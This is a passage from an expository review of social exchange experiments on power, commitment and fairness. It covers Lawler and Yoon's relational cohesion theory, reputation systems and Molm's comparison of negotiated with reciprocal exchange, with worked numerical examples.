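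| Chance that C delivers | B's highest share, risk-neutral | Index | B's highest share, risk-averse | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.0 | 100% | 23.0 | 100% |
| 90% | 20.7 | 79% | 18.6 | 60% |
| 80% | 18.4 | 58% | 14.7 | 25% |
| 70% | 16.1 | 37% | 12.0 | 0% |
| 60% | 13.8 | 16% | 12.0 | 0% |

In the table, A and B are assumed to split evenly when C's best offer is worth less than 12 to B, as two people without alternatives would. A fairly small doubt about C removes much of B's advantage. If C cheats one time in five, a risk-neutral B loses more than 40 percent of it, and a risk-averse B loses three quarters.

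Only part of this is restraint. In Emerson's terms, an unreliable C makes B more dependent on A, so a risk-neutral B who settles for 18.4 points has used all the power the position gives. The index is only 58 percent for that deal because its ceiling of 23 is calculated as if both partners were equally reliable. The further drop to 14.7 comes from B's dislike of risk, and would not occur with a payoff-maximizing agent.

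Such an agent would also test C. If C delivers and B takes this as proof of honesty, A has to match C's bids in full from then on. B can then get up to 4.6 points more in every remaining round than the 18.4 it could otherwise get from A. When many rounds remain, a single trial risks few points compared with this gain, although A may resent it. B's fear of being cheated therefore protects A best near the end of a session, or when B is too cautious to experiment.

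If C is honest but unknown to B, it has reason to seek that trial. It can offer better terms in the first deal and hope to recover what it gave up once B trusts both partners. In the line, however, that trust makes A and C bid against each other again, and C may end up with 1 point per trade. C gains from being trusted only if A does not match its offers.

### Whether inequality fell

Few experiments have measured how profits are divided when partners may cheat and positions are unequal. Rice's experiment with breakable agreements comes closest, but these agreements encouraged commitment only in the network where everyone could find a partner. In his T-shaped network, the threat of exclusion probably offset the fear of being cheated. An outer person who is desperate to trade offers nearly everything, and 23 points from a partner who delivers 80 percent of the time average about 18, which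 is more than 14 from a partner who always delivers.

Rice argued that profits became more equal where commitment grew. But B also has a direct reason to demand less of a partner who can break a promise. If B asks A for 23 points, A loses almost nothing by refusing to deliver and may enjoy doing so. If B asks for only 14, A has a good trade to protect. An experimenter could isolate the effect of staying with a reliable partner by making every agreement with A binding and letting only C cheat, at a rate known to everyone. B's share could then be compared with the figures in the table. If B got less than a risk-neutral person should, the natural explanation would be aversion to risk or attachment to A.

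Molm and Savage describe an experiment that Scott Savage ran in 2010 and 2011 on a related choice, whether to stay in an exchange network or leave for another. Savage varied whether people bargained or gave benefits without an agreement, how much power they had, and what they knew about the opportunity to leave. In the preliminary results, people who gave without an agreement were more likely to stay. An advantaged person who would not leave has lost one possible threat, but the finding cannot show that inequality fell because it concerns who stayed, not how they divided the benefits.

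The case that uncertainty reduces power use rests on Kollock's and Yamagishi's evidence that uncertainty produces commitment, and on the fairly safe argument that B's threat to leave is weaker when C may cheat. There is little direct evidence on profits. The effect probably exists, but these experiments don't show how large it is in a strong-power network.

### Ratings in place of a known partner

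Online marketplaces let a buyer check how a stranger has treated others. This should weaken the reason for commitment that Kollock identified. If C has a long record of honest trades, B no longer needs to stay with A for safety, and B's threat to leave becomes credible again. A good rating for C therefore moves B from one of the lower rows of the table toward the top. Ratings may make it easier for people in strong positions to exploit their power, even though ratings also make everyone more honest.

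Whether ratings reduce the danger of cheating depends on their design. Yamagishi and Matsuda ran an experiment on an Internet trading network, published in 2003, in which sellers knew more than buyers about the quality of their goods. Cheshire and Cook report that a system that recorded dishonest trades produced better quality at first, but sellers with bad records then took new identities. Recording honest trades worked better in the long run, because sellers who changed identities lost their good records. A good rating can also be too hard to earn. In a simulation by Whitmeyer, a demanding standard helped when few traders were dishonest, but when many were, some traders who would have cooperated lacked good ratings, and others missed the chance to trade with them.

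Strahringer and Corten, in *How Do Reputation Systems Affect Commitment and Social Cohesion in Economic Exchange?*, tested directly whether ratings make commitment unnecessary. They put 168 subjects, mostly students, into groups of six and let any two members trade, for 20 to 30 rounds. Each subject started every round with 15 units, and earned 1 cent for each unit kept and 3 cents for each unit received from a partner. Two subjects first agreed how many units each would send. Each then received 5 more units and could send up to 5 units more or fewer than agreed. Subjects in the baseline condition saw only how previous partners had treated them, while those in the reputation condition saw how everyone had treated everyone.

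Ratings made people more generous. Subjects earned 50.4 cents per round with ratings and 47.0 without, a difference of about 7 percent. But ratings did not make people less loyal. In both conditions, trade between strangers fell sharply during the first ten rounds. Past trades raised the chance that two people would trade again by an average of 4.3 percentage points with ratings and 3.4 without, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.24). Subjects with ratings also changed partners less often in the later rounds. Strahringer and Corten say this was partly because people with similar reputations tended to trade with each other.

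They also report that slightly fewer pairs ever traded in the reputation condition, 57.1 percent compared with 60.5 percent, and describe the difference as highly significant. With 210 possible pairs in each condition, the difference is about seven pairs, too few to support any conclusion.

One reason ratings mattered so little for loyalty may be that cheating did little harm. Suppose two subjects agree to exchange 15 units for 15, and one sends only 10. The cheat earns 55 cents and the victim 35, while both would have earned 50 by keeping the agreement. The victim still earns much more than the 20 cents for not trading, whereas a cheated trader in the earlier example got nothing. People with less to fear from cheating have less need of a known partner for protection, so ratings can do less to reduce that need. If the temptation had been stronger and the losses heavier, ratings might well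 have reduced commitment, as Strahringer and Corten expected.

Their subjects also had no structural advantage, since everyone could trade with everyone. Subjects with a poor reputation could compensate by conceding units in the negotiation, so a good reputation brought some bargaining power. Subjects had to earn this advantage through good behavior and could lose it by cheating, whereas B in the line keeps its advantage however it behaves. In such a network, ratings could also change power use without changing loyalty, because B could keep trading with A in every round and use C's good rating to obtain a larger share.

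At the end of the session, subjects could give each group member up to 1 euro, and they answered questions about how close and united they felt to each one. Cooperative treatment raised both measures of attachment in both conditions, but with ratings the effect was about two fifths weaker for gifts and about a third weaker for the questionnaire. A subject who received extra units from a rated partner could not tell whether the partner valued the relation or wanted a good record. Overall attachment was still no lower with ratings. Gifts averaged 28 cents, compared with 25 in the baseline, and the questionnaire scores were the same. In both conditions, people felt closer to partners they had traded with more often.

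## Lawler and Yoon's experiments on cohesion and emotion

In the 1990s, long before Strahringer and Corten's experiment, the sociologists Edward Lawler and Jeongkoo Yoon built a theory connecting frequent trade to attachment. According to their relational cohesion theory, people who keep reaching agreements with each other come to value the relation itself, in addition to what they earn from it. Relational cohesion is how strongly exchange partners see their relation as a unit that holds together. Cohesion gives B a reason to stay with A even if C is perfectly honest, and perhaps a reason to demand less. The attachment is an affective commitment, a positive feeling toward a partner or a relation that experimenters measure by questionnaire.

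### From frequent trade to commitment

In *Relational Cohesion Theory*, Lawler (2010) describes a process that begins with people trading with whoever offers them the most and caring only about their own reward. Those who depend heavily and about equally on each other reach agreements often. Each agreement gives them what Lawler calls an "emotional buzz", a mild, everyday good feeling, while failed talks make them feel bad. Since neither could have reached the agreement alone, they credit part of the feeling to their relation, begin to see the relation as something that holds them together, and become willing to make sacrifices for it.

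high and equal dependence → frequent exchange → positive emotion → perceived cohesion → commitment

Mutual dependence leads to commitment only by leading people to agree often and enjoy their exchanges. Two people who need each other but keep failing to agree should not become committed, nor should two people who trade often without enjoying it.

Because this process has so many steps, an experimenter could confirm every one and still find that people in different power structures are almost equally committed. Suppose that a difference of one standard deviation at any step produces a difference of half a standard deviation at the next, which would be a respectable result in social psychology. After four steps, a difference of one standard deviation in dependence would produce a difference of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06, standard deviations in commitment.

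### Relative and total power

Emerson's power advantage is the difference between X's power over Y and Y's power over X. Lawler and Yoon (1995), in *Structural Power and Emotional Processes in Negotiation*, add total power, which is the sum of the two. Both parties can gain power over each other at the same time. For example, if two firms each lose their other suppliers and customers, they need each other more, though their relative power may not change.

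For example, suppose X and Y are dividing the usual 24 points, and let X's power over Y be what Y would lose by taking its best alternative instead of an even split. That loss is 12 minus the value of Y's alternative. Likewise, Y's power over X is 12 minus the value of X's alternative.

| Relation | X's alternative | Y's alternative | X's power over Y | Y's power over X | Total power | X's advantage |
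|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High total, equal | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| High total, unequal | 4 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 20 | 4 |
| Low total, equal | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Low total, unequal | 11 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

Total power here equals 24 minus the sum of the two alternatives, which is what X and Y gain together by agreeing. Relative power affects how they divide the points. If X and Y split the gain from agreeing equally, the result is 14 to 10 in both unequal relations, but the pair loses 20 points by failing to agree when total power is high and only 6 when it is low. Lawler and Yoon summarize earlier research on single negotiations, which found that people were more likely to agree when total dependence was high and when dependence was equal.

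In the line A–B–C, competition damages both conditions. When C first offers B 12 points, B's alternative to A is worth 12 and A's alternative to B is worth nothing, so the total power in the A–B relation is 12 and B's advantage is also 12. Once C offers 23, total power falls to 1, B's advantage rises to 23, and B has almost no need of A in particular. Lawler and Yoon instead had in mind a line of four people, in which each of the two partners they studied has one alternative and both do better with each other than with that alternative.

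### The three experiments of 1996

Lawler and Yoon tested the theory in 1996 with three experiments, each on a different form of commitment. According to a National Science Foundation grant summary, the plan was to divide 80 same-sex pairs in each experiment among four bargaining conditions. Experiments in this line of research typically compare high with low mutual dependence and equal with unequal dependence, as the four rows of the table do.

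One experiment measured whether people stayed with their partner when an attractive alternative became available. Another measured whether they gave each other token gifts, with no return required. The third let them contribute to a joint venture in which each could profit from the other's contribution without making one. Suppose each person can put 4 points into a fund, which grows by half before the two share it equally. A contribution of 4 points returns 3 to the contributor and 3 to the partner. Each person therefore loses 1 point by contributing, whatever the partner does, but if both contribute, each gains 2.

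The results of all three experiments supported the theory. Because the experimenters controlled the power conditions, the results are good evidence that these conditions affect commitment. The role of feeling is harder to establish, since people who agree more often also earn more. A pair that agrees in 18 of 20 rounds trades twice as often as a pair that agrees in 9, and some of its good feeling may be satisfaction with the pay. An experimenter could test this by adjusting the value of each trade so that both pairs earned the same total.

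It is also unclear how much these forms of commitment limit power use. B could take 20 of the 24 points in every round, give A a token gift of 1 point each time, and still count as committed. The gifts would reduce the index of power use only from 73 to 64 percent. Staying with A is more likely to limit power use, if B also stops using C's offers as a threat.

Lawler and Yoon cite a 1986 experiment by Carnevale and Isen in which people in a positive mood who bargained face to face used fewer contentious tactics and reached agreements that were worth more to the two sides combined, though not necessarily more equal. In 1993, Kramer, Newton and Pommerenke replicated the result and found that people in a positive mood were also more optimistic about future negotiations. A cheerful B might therefore press A less hard, or demand more because B expects A to agree.

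### Predictability as a second path

Frequent trade also teaches partners what to expect from each other. In Kollock's markets, uncertainty came from the experimenter, who hid the quality of the goods. Thye, Lawler and Yoon (2008), in *Social Exchange and the Maintenance of Order in Status-Stratified Systems*, describe an experiment they published in 2000 in which trading reduced uncertainty. People who exchanged frequently found each other more predictable, which made them more willing to risk new ventures together. Later versions of the theory include this process alongside the emotional one, and Lawler and Yoon had already treated the two as complementary in 1996.

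Being able to predict A's behavior gives B a sound reason to stay with A or to enter a joint venture with A, but no reason to give A points when no further trade is possible. A gift in the last round is therefore better evidence of feeling than the other forms of commitment, loyalty and joint investment. In an earlier round, B could give up a few points simply to keep A cooperative.

The two paths may have opposite effects on power use. B may demand less because it likes A, but after bargaining with A twenty times, B also knows how little A will accept. In the earlier example, with 17 points on offer, demanding 20 was worthwhile for B only if the chance of success was better than 85 percent. B may have no idea of that chance with a stranger, whereas long experience with A may show that A always gives in. A payoff-maximizing B then has one less reason for caution and will use what it has learned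 to take more.

People also become more attached to relations they feel they have chosen. Lawler, Thye and Yoon (2006), in *Commitment in structurally enabled and induced exchange relations*, compared relations that a network makes possible (enabled) with relations that it pushes people into (induced), such as the pairings in the kite-shaped network, where one person has only one possible partner. People in enabled relations felt more in control, had more positive emotions, perceived more cohesion and showed more commitment. In the line A–B–C, B can choose between two partners, while A can only exchange with B or not exchange at all. If a sense of choice were all that mattered, B would become more attached than A, which is what restraint requires.

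### Unequal power and group identity

However, B's advantage may prevent this attachment. In Lawler and Yoon's 1998 experiment, reported in *Network structure and emotion in exchange relations*, good feeling produced cohesion only between partners of equal power. They had predicted just that the process would be more evident between equals. They concluded that a network with both equal and unequal relations is more likely to develop pockets of cohesion among equals.

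According to Thye and colleagues, who also draw on these data, weaker partners report less pleasure and satisfaction than stronger ones, but they still feel better when a trade succeeds than when it fails, unless their power is extremely low. Thye and colleagues take this to mean that unequal power weakens cohesion without always preventing it. If so, the process may break down after the good feeling arises, when people would have to connect it with their relation.

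This considerably limits what cohesion can explain. Two equals have no structural advantage to give up, so they would split the points about evenly even if they felt nothing for each other. In a network like A–B–C, where B has the most to give up, the bond is weakest. Cohesion is most useful for explaining restraint in moderately unequal relations, where the partners still need each other.

Group identity reduced exploitation by central actors in the same experiment, and it does not have this limitation. Lawler and Yoon had also expected a shared identity to weaken the link between frequent trade and cohesion within pairs, since people who see everyone as one group have less reason to single out a partner. It did not, so group identity and cohesion within pairs seem to restrain exploitation separately.

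Central actors may take less because they see the others as members of their own group, but the peripheral actors may also compete less with each other. Suppose that A and C, as members of one group, are reluctant to outbid each other, so that the best offer to B rises by a point only every second round. Over twelve rounds, B's share then climbs from 12 to 17 points instead of 23, and averages 14.5. The index of power use falls from 50 to 23 percent even though B accepts the best offer every time. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could have a computer make identical offers in the names of A and C, and vary only whether B believes that they belong to B's group. If B took less when it believed they did, the difference would be due to B's own restraint.

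### Why equal partners credit the relation

In *The affect theory of social exchange* (2001), Lawler proposed a theory to explain when people connect their feelings with a relation. He treats emotions as internal rewards and punishments, and lists several that occur regularly in exchange: pleasure at a successful trade, shame about the terms one has accepted, gratitude toward a conciliatory partner and anger at a hostile one. These emotions affect the relation differently because people hold different things responsible for them.

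Bargaining is a joint task, since an agreement requires both sides. The more people feel they share responsibility for the result, the more they credit the relation for their good feelings, and the more willing they are to do something for the relation. Lawler argues that if people credit only themselves, repeated success should not affect cohesion, no matter how good it feels.

This could explain why the process breaks down when power is unequal. A B who gets 20 of the 24 points can easily credit skill or a good position. A, who gets 4, may be ashamed of having accepted so little or angry with B for asking. B is pleased with the agreement, but neither has much reason to credit the relation for it. After an even split, each can more readily see the result as something they achieved together. If so, a B who knows about C's weakness should also feel less attached than one who doesn't, because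 the first can see that the extra points come from that weakness.

The form of exchange should matter for the same reason. Responsibility is easiest to share when people produce something together. Two people who bargain also have to act jointly, whereas in reciprocal exchange each side gives separately. Responsibility is hardest to share when people help one person and receive help from another. Lawler reported in 2010 that experiments supported the proposed sequence, in which exchange produces emotion and emotion produces cohesion, in three-person groups working on a joint venture, in four-person networks and in different forms of exchange. Molm, however, disputes that negotiation binds partners more than reciprocal exchange does.

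### Attachment to a whole network

People can also develop good feelings about a group. In *The emergence of embedded relations and group formation in networks of competition*, Thye, Lawler and Yoon (2011) studied when people who compete for trades come to see themselves as members of a group and share resources with one another, even against their own interest. They argued that how many people the network allows to trade and how unequal their power is both affect emotions and perceptions, which in turn lead people to act for the group.

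A four-person line lets everyone trade in a round, whereas A–B–C and Rice's T-shaped network leave people out. Inclusion and equality usually go together in such networks, but in the unbalanced network of 1978 everyone could find a partner despite the inequality. Comparing that network with a balanced one of the same shape would show whether inequality reduces sharing even when nobody has to be left out.

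It is unclear whether strong or weak actors should feel closer to the group. In the twelve rounds of the bidding example, B completes twelve trades, and A and C complete six each. If every completed trade adds some good feeling, B has twice as many occasions for it. B also divides its trades evenly between A and C, so it may become more attached to the network than to either partner. B should therefore act in a more group-minded way than A or C. However, B may credit the success to its own bargaining, in which case frequent trade would not create this attachment.

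Sharing between trades can also make a strong actor look more exploitative than it is. If B takes 23 points from A and then hands 3 back, the index of power use is 100 percent when calculated from their agreement but 73 percent when calculated from what B keeps. Experimenters who record only the agreed terms would miss this restraint, which might be common in networks whose members see themselves as a group. Thye, Vincent and colleagues (2014) review the first twenty-five years of this research in *Relational cohesion, social commitments, and person-togroup ties* and describe how ties between individuals and groups became a larger part of it.

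### Good feeling about unequal terms

Good feelings may restrain powerful actors, but they may also make weaker ones content with a poor deal. In an experiment by Thye and Witkowski, which Thye, Lawler and Yoon analyze in their 2008 chapter, bargaining partners were equally satisfied despite very unequal profits. White men bargained with African-American women by computer from separate rooms. All were students at a large university in the American South. Neither partner had anyone else to trade with, and their resources were worth the same, so they had equal structural power.

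Each pair could divide 30 poker chips in each of 60 rounds. In two conditions, the experimenters told both subjects their partner's race and gender, and said that the man had scored higher on a test of "meaning insight". In these conditions, status gave the men an advantage, although alternatives gave neither side one, and the men received about 75 percent of the chips in the final ten rounds. This corresponds to 18 of 24 points, or an index of 55 percent, roughly what Lewis and Willer's proselfs achieved in a strong-power position.

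The status information may not have caused all of the difference. In a control condition, the experimenters told each subject that their partner shared their race and gender. The men still earned significantly more, so men and women in the study may also have bargained differently.

Despite the unequal profits, the men and women did not differ significantly in how pleased or interested they said they were, and on average both groups reported positive feelings. The comparison was imprecise, however. In one condition, the men scored 7 points higher on a 300-point index of pleasure, but the data are also compatible with a difference of about 20 points.

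Pairs that traded more often also reported more pleasure. The standardized effect of frequency was 0.41 for the men and 0.70 for the women, controlling for the difference in their profits and the experimental condition. Thye and colleagues see this as the process that relational cohesion theory describes. Pay could again explain the result. At 7.5 chips per trade, a woman who reached agreement in 50 rounds earned 375 chips, while one who did so in 30 earned 225, so the first had good reason to be more pleased whatever she thought of her partner. Pairs that got on well from the start may also have found it easier to agree.

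Thye and colleagues combine cohesion with ideas about status to explain why the women accepted the terms. People may value a resource more because of who owns it, as with a cigar humidor that once belonged to a president, so the men's chips may have seemed worth more. Common beliefs about who earns more may also have made the early inequality look normal. Repeated trade then confirmed the pattern while making both partners feel good.

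The women may not have known how unequal the terms were, though. The screen showed them their own requests and earnings, but apparently not their partner's earnings. People can be content with 7.5 chips if they do not know that the other side is getting 22.5. The pairs also failed to agree in about 32 percent of the 60 rounds, even though both then earned nothing. Some of these failures may have been refusals of poor terms, which would be evidence against the idea that the women generally accepted inequality.

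If good feeling can still make unequal terms acceptable, its effect depends on when it develops. If A and B become attached while they are splitting the points evenly, B has to break an established pattern to demand more, and may prefer not to. If they become attached after competition from C has raised B's share to 18, the established pattern favors B. If A is content with 6 points, A has less reason to hold out for more or to combine with C, and B can keep most of the advantage without threatening anyone.

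## Molm's comparison of negotiated and reciprocal exchange

Colleagues who help each other with their work and friends who take each other out to dinner rarely bargain over terms. The classical exchange theorists left bargaining out of their theories. In *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange*, Molm, Peterson and Takahashi (1999) observe that most later theorists have studied only bargaining with binding agreements. Linda Molm, a sociologist at the University of Arizona, and her co-workers compared such bargaining with reciprocal exchange, in which people give without knowing whether, when or how much the other side will return. They predicted that people would use structural power less in reciprocal exchange. If they are right, some of the restraint comes from the way people trade rather than from their sense of fairness or their history with a partner.

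### How a strong position pays in each form

When people in the line A–B–C negotiate, B gains because A and C outbid each other. Reciprocal exchange has no bidding. In each round, B decides whether to give to A or to C, while A and C each decide whether to give to B. B can therefore receive from both in the same round, whereas in negotiation an agreement with A rules out one with C. Molm, Collett and Schaefer (2006), in *Conflict and Fairness in Social Exchange*, give the example of an influential politician who enjoys favors from many supporters and may or may not return them. B likewise profits by giving to each partner less often than that partner gives to B.

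How much B can gain this way depends on what A and C do when B passes them over. Suppose each person can give 12 points to one partner per round, and the giver loses nothing except the chance to give to somebody else. B alternates between A and C, and everybody gives in round 1. Patient partners stop giving only after B has passed them over twice in a row. Strict partners give only if B gave to them in the previous round. For comparison, the table also shows B's share in the earlier bidding example.

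| Round | Negotiated: B's share of 24 points | Reciprocal: B gives to | B receives from patient partners | B receives from strict partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | A | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 13 | C | 24 | 12 |
| 3 | 14 | A | 24 | 12 |
| 4 | 15 | C | 24 | 12 |
| 5 | 16 | A | 24 | 12 |
| 6 | 17 | C | 24 | 12 |

B's shares can be compared across the two forms, but B's totals cannot, because the reciprocal version has more points to hand out. A patient partner gives B 12 points per round and gets back 6 on average, so B receives two thirds of the points in each relation. That is equivalent to 16 of 24 points, or an index of power use of 36 percent. B has this advantage from the start, whereas in negotiation B does not reach it until round 5, after which B's share keeps growing. With strict partners, B's advantage disappears after the first round, and B would earn just as much by giving to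 A every time.

B cannot know in advance whether a partner is patient or strict. In negotiated exchange, B knows what C is offering before turning A down, so B can compare offers safely. In reciprocal exchange, B has to turn away from A before finding out whether C will respond and whether A will keep giving.

Suppose B and A have been giving to each other in every round, and B considers alternating between A and C. There is a 55 percent chance that A will keep giving and, independently, a 55 percent chance that C will start giving, and the outcome will last for the rest of the session. B will get 24 points per round if both give, 12 if only one does and nothing if neither does. B would average 13.2 points per round by alternating and 12 by staying with A, so a payoff-maximizing B would alternate. But B would have about a one in five chance of getting nothing. A person who minds a loss twice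 as much as they enjoy an equal gain would stay with A.

Molm argued in 2003 that theorists who compare the two forms of exchange must allow for a wider range of motives in self-interested people, including avoiding losses and reciprocating as well as maximizing rewards. If B holds back for fear of loss, B's restraint has little to do with A's welfare, though A benefits from it.

### Whether people used less power

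The 1999 experiment tested whether the form of exchange changes how the availability of alternative partners affects power use. Average power use was lower in reciprocal exchange, as Molm and colleagues had predicted. The results supported the theory's reasoning but only partly supported its specific predictions. *Power, Trust, and Fairness* (2003), Molm's summary of the research program, restates the general finding that power use is weaker in reciprocal exchange than in equivalent negotiated exchange. People in strong positions also explored other partners less in reciprocal exchange, which Bianchi explains as a way of coping with its greater risk.

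After this partial failure, Molm and her co-workers wondered about the different time perspectives that the two forms require. In the bidding example, B does well by taking the better offer in each round and never has to think ahead. In reciprocal exchange, B gains immediately by neglecting a partner but loses later. Suppose that B loses 4 points by giving to A, and that A stops giving B 12 points per round as soon as B fails to give. B will keep the 4 points if B considers only the current round, but will give if B expects even one more. Two people in the same network position may thus use very different amounts of power depending on how far ahead they look, and a prediction based only on the network would miss this difference.

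Lower power use in reciprocal exchange may reflect the payoffs rather than restraint. In the line with free giving, B can receive at most 24 points per round and gives away 12, so B's share of the points cannot exceed two thirds as long as B gives in every round. B could make the outcome more unequal by giving nothing, but would earn no more points and might lose a partner. A payoff-maximizing B would therefore stop at an index of 36 percent in reciprocal exchange but reach 100 percent in negotiation. Finding these two figures in an experiment would not show that people are kinder when they do not bargain.

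The ceiling also depends on the network. If B had three partners who each kept giving through two missed rounds in a row, it could give to each in turn and receive 36 points per round for the 12 it gave. That is three quarters of the total, or an index of 55 percent. Structural power therefore still matters in reciprocal exchange, as Molm found in the experiment on the value of alternatives. But measuring how much of it people leave unused requires comparing power use in each form of exchange with the most that a payoff-maximizing agent could get in that form.

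### Trust and its effect on the strong side

Classical exchange theorists proposed that trust develops more easily when people exchange without explicit bargaining or binding agreements. *Risk and trust in social exchange* reports an experiment that tested this and found stronger trust and affective commitment in reciprocal exchange than in negotiated exchange. Signs that a partner was trustworthy also had more effect on trust in reciprocal exchange. As in Kollock's rubber market, people can show that they are trustworthy only when they could have cheated, and binding agreements remove the chance to cheat.

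Trust can lead B to take less, but it can also let B take more. A B who has grown fond of A may give to A more often. But an A who trusts B will be more patient, because it expects B to come back after a missed round. In the example, B collects 144 points in six rounds from patient partners and 84 from strict ones. The questionnaire results show that people in reciprocal exchange feel more trust, but they don't show which effect is larger, so they don't establish that trust is why B takes less.

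Weak actors' attachment may also keep them in a network that treats them badly. Molm and Savage observed loyalty to a network after reciprocal exchange. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Savage and Sommer (2016) propose an explanation specific to disadvantaged people, which is that when they get a chance to leave, those with a history of reciprocal exchange are more likely to come to see their network as a group. If that makes them stay, B keeps the partners on whom its advantage depends.

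### Why people judge a bargaining partner less fair

*In the eye of the beholder* (Molm, Peterson and Takahashi, 2003) reports three experiments in which people judged their partners less fair in negotiated exchange than in reciprocal exchange, and were less willing to enter into unequal exchanges with them. This held for several levels of inequality and for variations within each form of exchange. Theories of procedural justice, which concern how people judge the way a decision is made, imply the opposite. In negotiation, both sides take part in the decision, know the terms beforehand and have to consent, and the agreement binds them both, so people should think better of a partner they have negotiated with.

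Molm attributes this to conflict of interest, which is present in all exchange but more visible in bargaining. Someone who agrees to take 10 of 24 points knows at once who did better, whereas friends who do each other favors over several months easily lose count. A demand for 14 points is also a deliberate act against the partner, while someone who fails to return a dinner invitation may be busy with other friends. In bargaining, every point for one side is visibly a point less for the other. The loss from an unreturned favor is less direct, as when the person who does most of the household work has less time for a career.

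In 2006, Molm, Collett and Schaefer tested this explanation by making reciprocal exchange more and more like bargaining. They assigned ten undergraduates to each of four forms of exchange. Every subject had two possible partners, both computer programs that the subject believed were people. Subjects could earn much more with the main partner, but on unequal terms, than with the other partner, who offered equal terms. In negotiation, for example, they divided 24 points with the main partner or split 4 points evenly with the other. In all four forms, the main partner was meant to get about 14 points for every 10 the subject got, and subjects could see what both had earned.

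| Form of exchange | How the main partner came out ahead | Part of the fairness gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal, fixed gifts | Both could give 14 points, but the partner gave less often | none |
| Reciprocal, variable gifts | The partner usually reciprocated, but gave 4 points fewer than it had received | 47% |
| Reciprocal, variable gifts at a direct cost | Each had 6 points to keep or give away; gifts tripled in value, and the partner gave one point fewer | about 64% |
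| Negotiated | The partner asked for about 14 of 24 points | 100% |

On a scale from 1 to 7, subjects who negotiated rated the fairness of their partner's behavior 1.93 points lower than subjects who exchanged fixed gifts. This is the gap shown in the table. Nearly half of it closed once the partner could choose how much to give, since a small gift is a more obvious slight than an occasional missing one. It closed a little more when subjects had to give from their own points. For example, a subject who gave 4 of the 6 points and kept 2 might get 3 points back, tripled to 9, for a total of 11. The partner kept 3 and received 12, for a total of 15. Ratings of how fair the distribution of points was followed the same pattern, with smaller differences. Subjects' opinion of the procedure did not vary systematically with the form of exchange.

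In all four forms, subjects correctly saw that their partner was ahead, so subjects who negotiated were not better informed about the inequality. They also did not get worse terms. The partner in the fixed-gift version returned a gift 64 percent of the time and gave 7 percent of the time when the subject had not given. A subject who gave in 60 percent of the rounds would therefore have received about 9.6 points for every 14 given, slightly less than the intended 10. Subjects still thought better of this partner than of the partner who negotiated.

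Negotiated sessions had 100 opportunities to exchange, while reciprocal sessions had 200, with each point worth half as much to keep pay similar. The additional contact might have made subjects think better of their partners, but it cannot explain the differences among the three reciprocal forms, which all had 200 opportunities. The trend across the four forms was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but ten subjects per form are too few to measure accurately the difference between one form and the next.

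Subjects' ratings of their partner's competitiveness and of conflict in the relation statistically accounted for the effect of the form of exchange on perceived fairness. Whether they blamed the partner or thought the partner had acted on purpose did not. This evidence is weaker than the finding that fairness ratings fell as the experimenters added features of bargaining, because subjects answered the questions about conflict and fairness in the same final questionnaire. A person who has decided that a partner is unfair will probably call the partner competitive too.

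Subjects exchanged with the main partner about twice as often in the fixed-gift form as in negotiation. Making reciprocal exchange more like bargaining did not change this much. Subjects gave to the partner in 60 percent of the opportunities with variable gifts and in 72 percent with a direct cost. Subjects who refused the partner could turn to an alternative that offered about 2 points instead of 10. Molm and colleagues interpret a refusal as a sign of resentment and one of the few ways to restore fairness.

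Some refusals were probably bargaining. A subject who rejected 10 points may have hoped to get 12, and a human partner might well have given in. But the program lowered its demand by only one point after the first offer, then repeated it until the five rounds of negotiation ended. A subject who held out for more got nothing, without meaning to sacrifice anything. Reciprocal exchanges cannot fail this way, because giving points does not require the partner's consent. The difference in frequency therefore exaggerates how much more negotiators resented their partners.

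These judgments don't easily explain why the strong use less power in reciprocal exchange. If weak actors object less to unequal reciprocal exchange, B should be able to impose more inequality there. Weak actors object more in negotiation, but in the line A–B–C, an A who turns down a bad offer loses the trade to C. Resentment limits B's share only if A and C both refuse, or if A can withhold something else that B values. B's fear of losing partners, or the lower ceiling in reciprocal exchange, more likely accounts for the difference.

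It is also uncertain whether conflict affects strong actors' judgments in the same way. The 2006 experiment also included groups in which the subject did as well as the main partner or better. The difference between negotiated and reciprocal exchange tended to shrink as the terms improved for the subject, but this trend was not statistically significant.

### The theory of reciprocity

In 2007, Molm, Collett and Schaefer combined these results in a theory of reciprocity, which explains how exchange produces solidarity. It starts from two features of an exchange: whether people get benefits back from the person they gave to, and whether benefits flow in one direction at a time or both at once. These features affect solidarity through three mechanisms.

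The risk of non-reciprocity is the danger of giving and getting nothing back. This risk is higher when nobody has promised a return, and it allows people to prove themselves trustworthy. Expressive value is what returning a benefit conveys, apart from what the benefit is worth. A colleague shows some regard for the relation by returning a favor unasked, but not by handing over what a contract requires. The salience of conflict is how much people notice that their interests are opposed, and it is highest when they divide something between them. The theory predicts that high risk and expressive value strengthen solidarity and salient conflict weakens it.

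The theory also covers generalized exchange, in which people receive benefits from someone other than the person they gave to. For example, A might help C, C might help D, and D might help A. Everyone depends on the goodwill of several people, nobody owes anything to a particular person, and what people give isn't directly tied to what they get. Solidarity should therefore be strongest in generalized exchange, weaker in direct reciprocal exchange and weakest in negotiated exchange. An experiment with networks of three and four people confirmed this order. According to Bianchi, the experimenters asked about trust, regard for the partner, and feelings of unity and commitment.

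Everyone in these networks had equal power. Bianchi regards this as a cautious test, because the mechanisms should be even stronger when power is unequal. But since nobody had an advantage to exploit, the experiment could not test whether solidarity restrains the use of power. It supports the theory's account of how people feel and does not show how people in a position like B's would divide profits.

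These feelings may not make B give up much. When Molm's subjects chose between relations, they gave more weight to instrumental value (what the benefits were worth to them) than to symbolic value (what the act of returning them expressed). If A's loyalty matters to B but C's gifts are worth twice as much, B will probably turn to C. Symbolic value is more likely to keep B with A when both partners offer about the same, and then B gives up little by staying.

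### The disagreement with Lawler

Lawler's affect theory predicts the opposite. It holds that shared responsibility creates attachment, so negotiation should bind people more than separate giving does. Molm does not dispute that negotiation has the more cooperative structure, but she thinks people experience it as more competitive. In her view, the cooperative structure may even make matters worse, because people who have to produce an agreement together may feel more entitled to fair treatment and be more willing to accept a loss to refuse an unfair partner.

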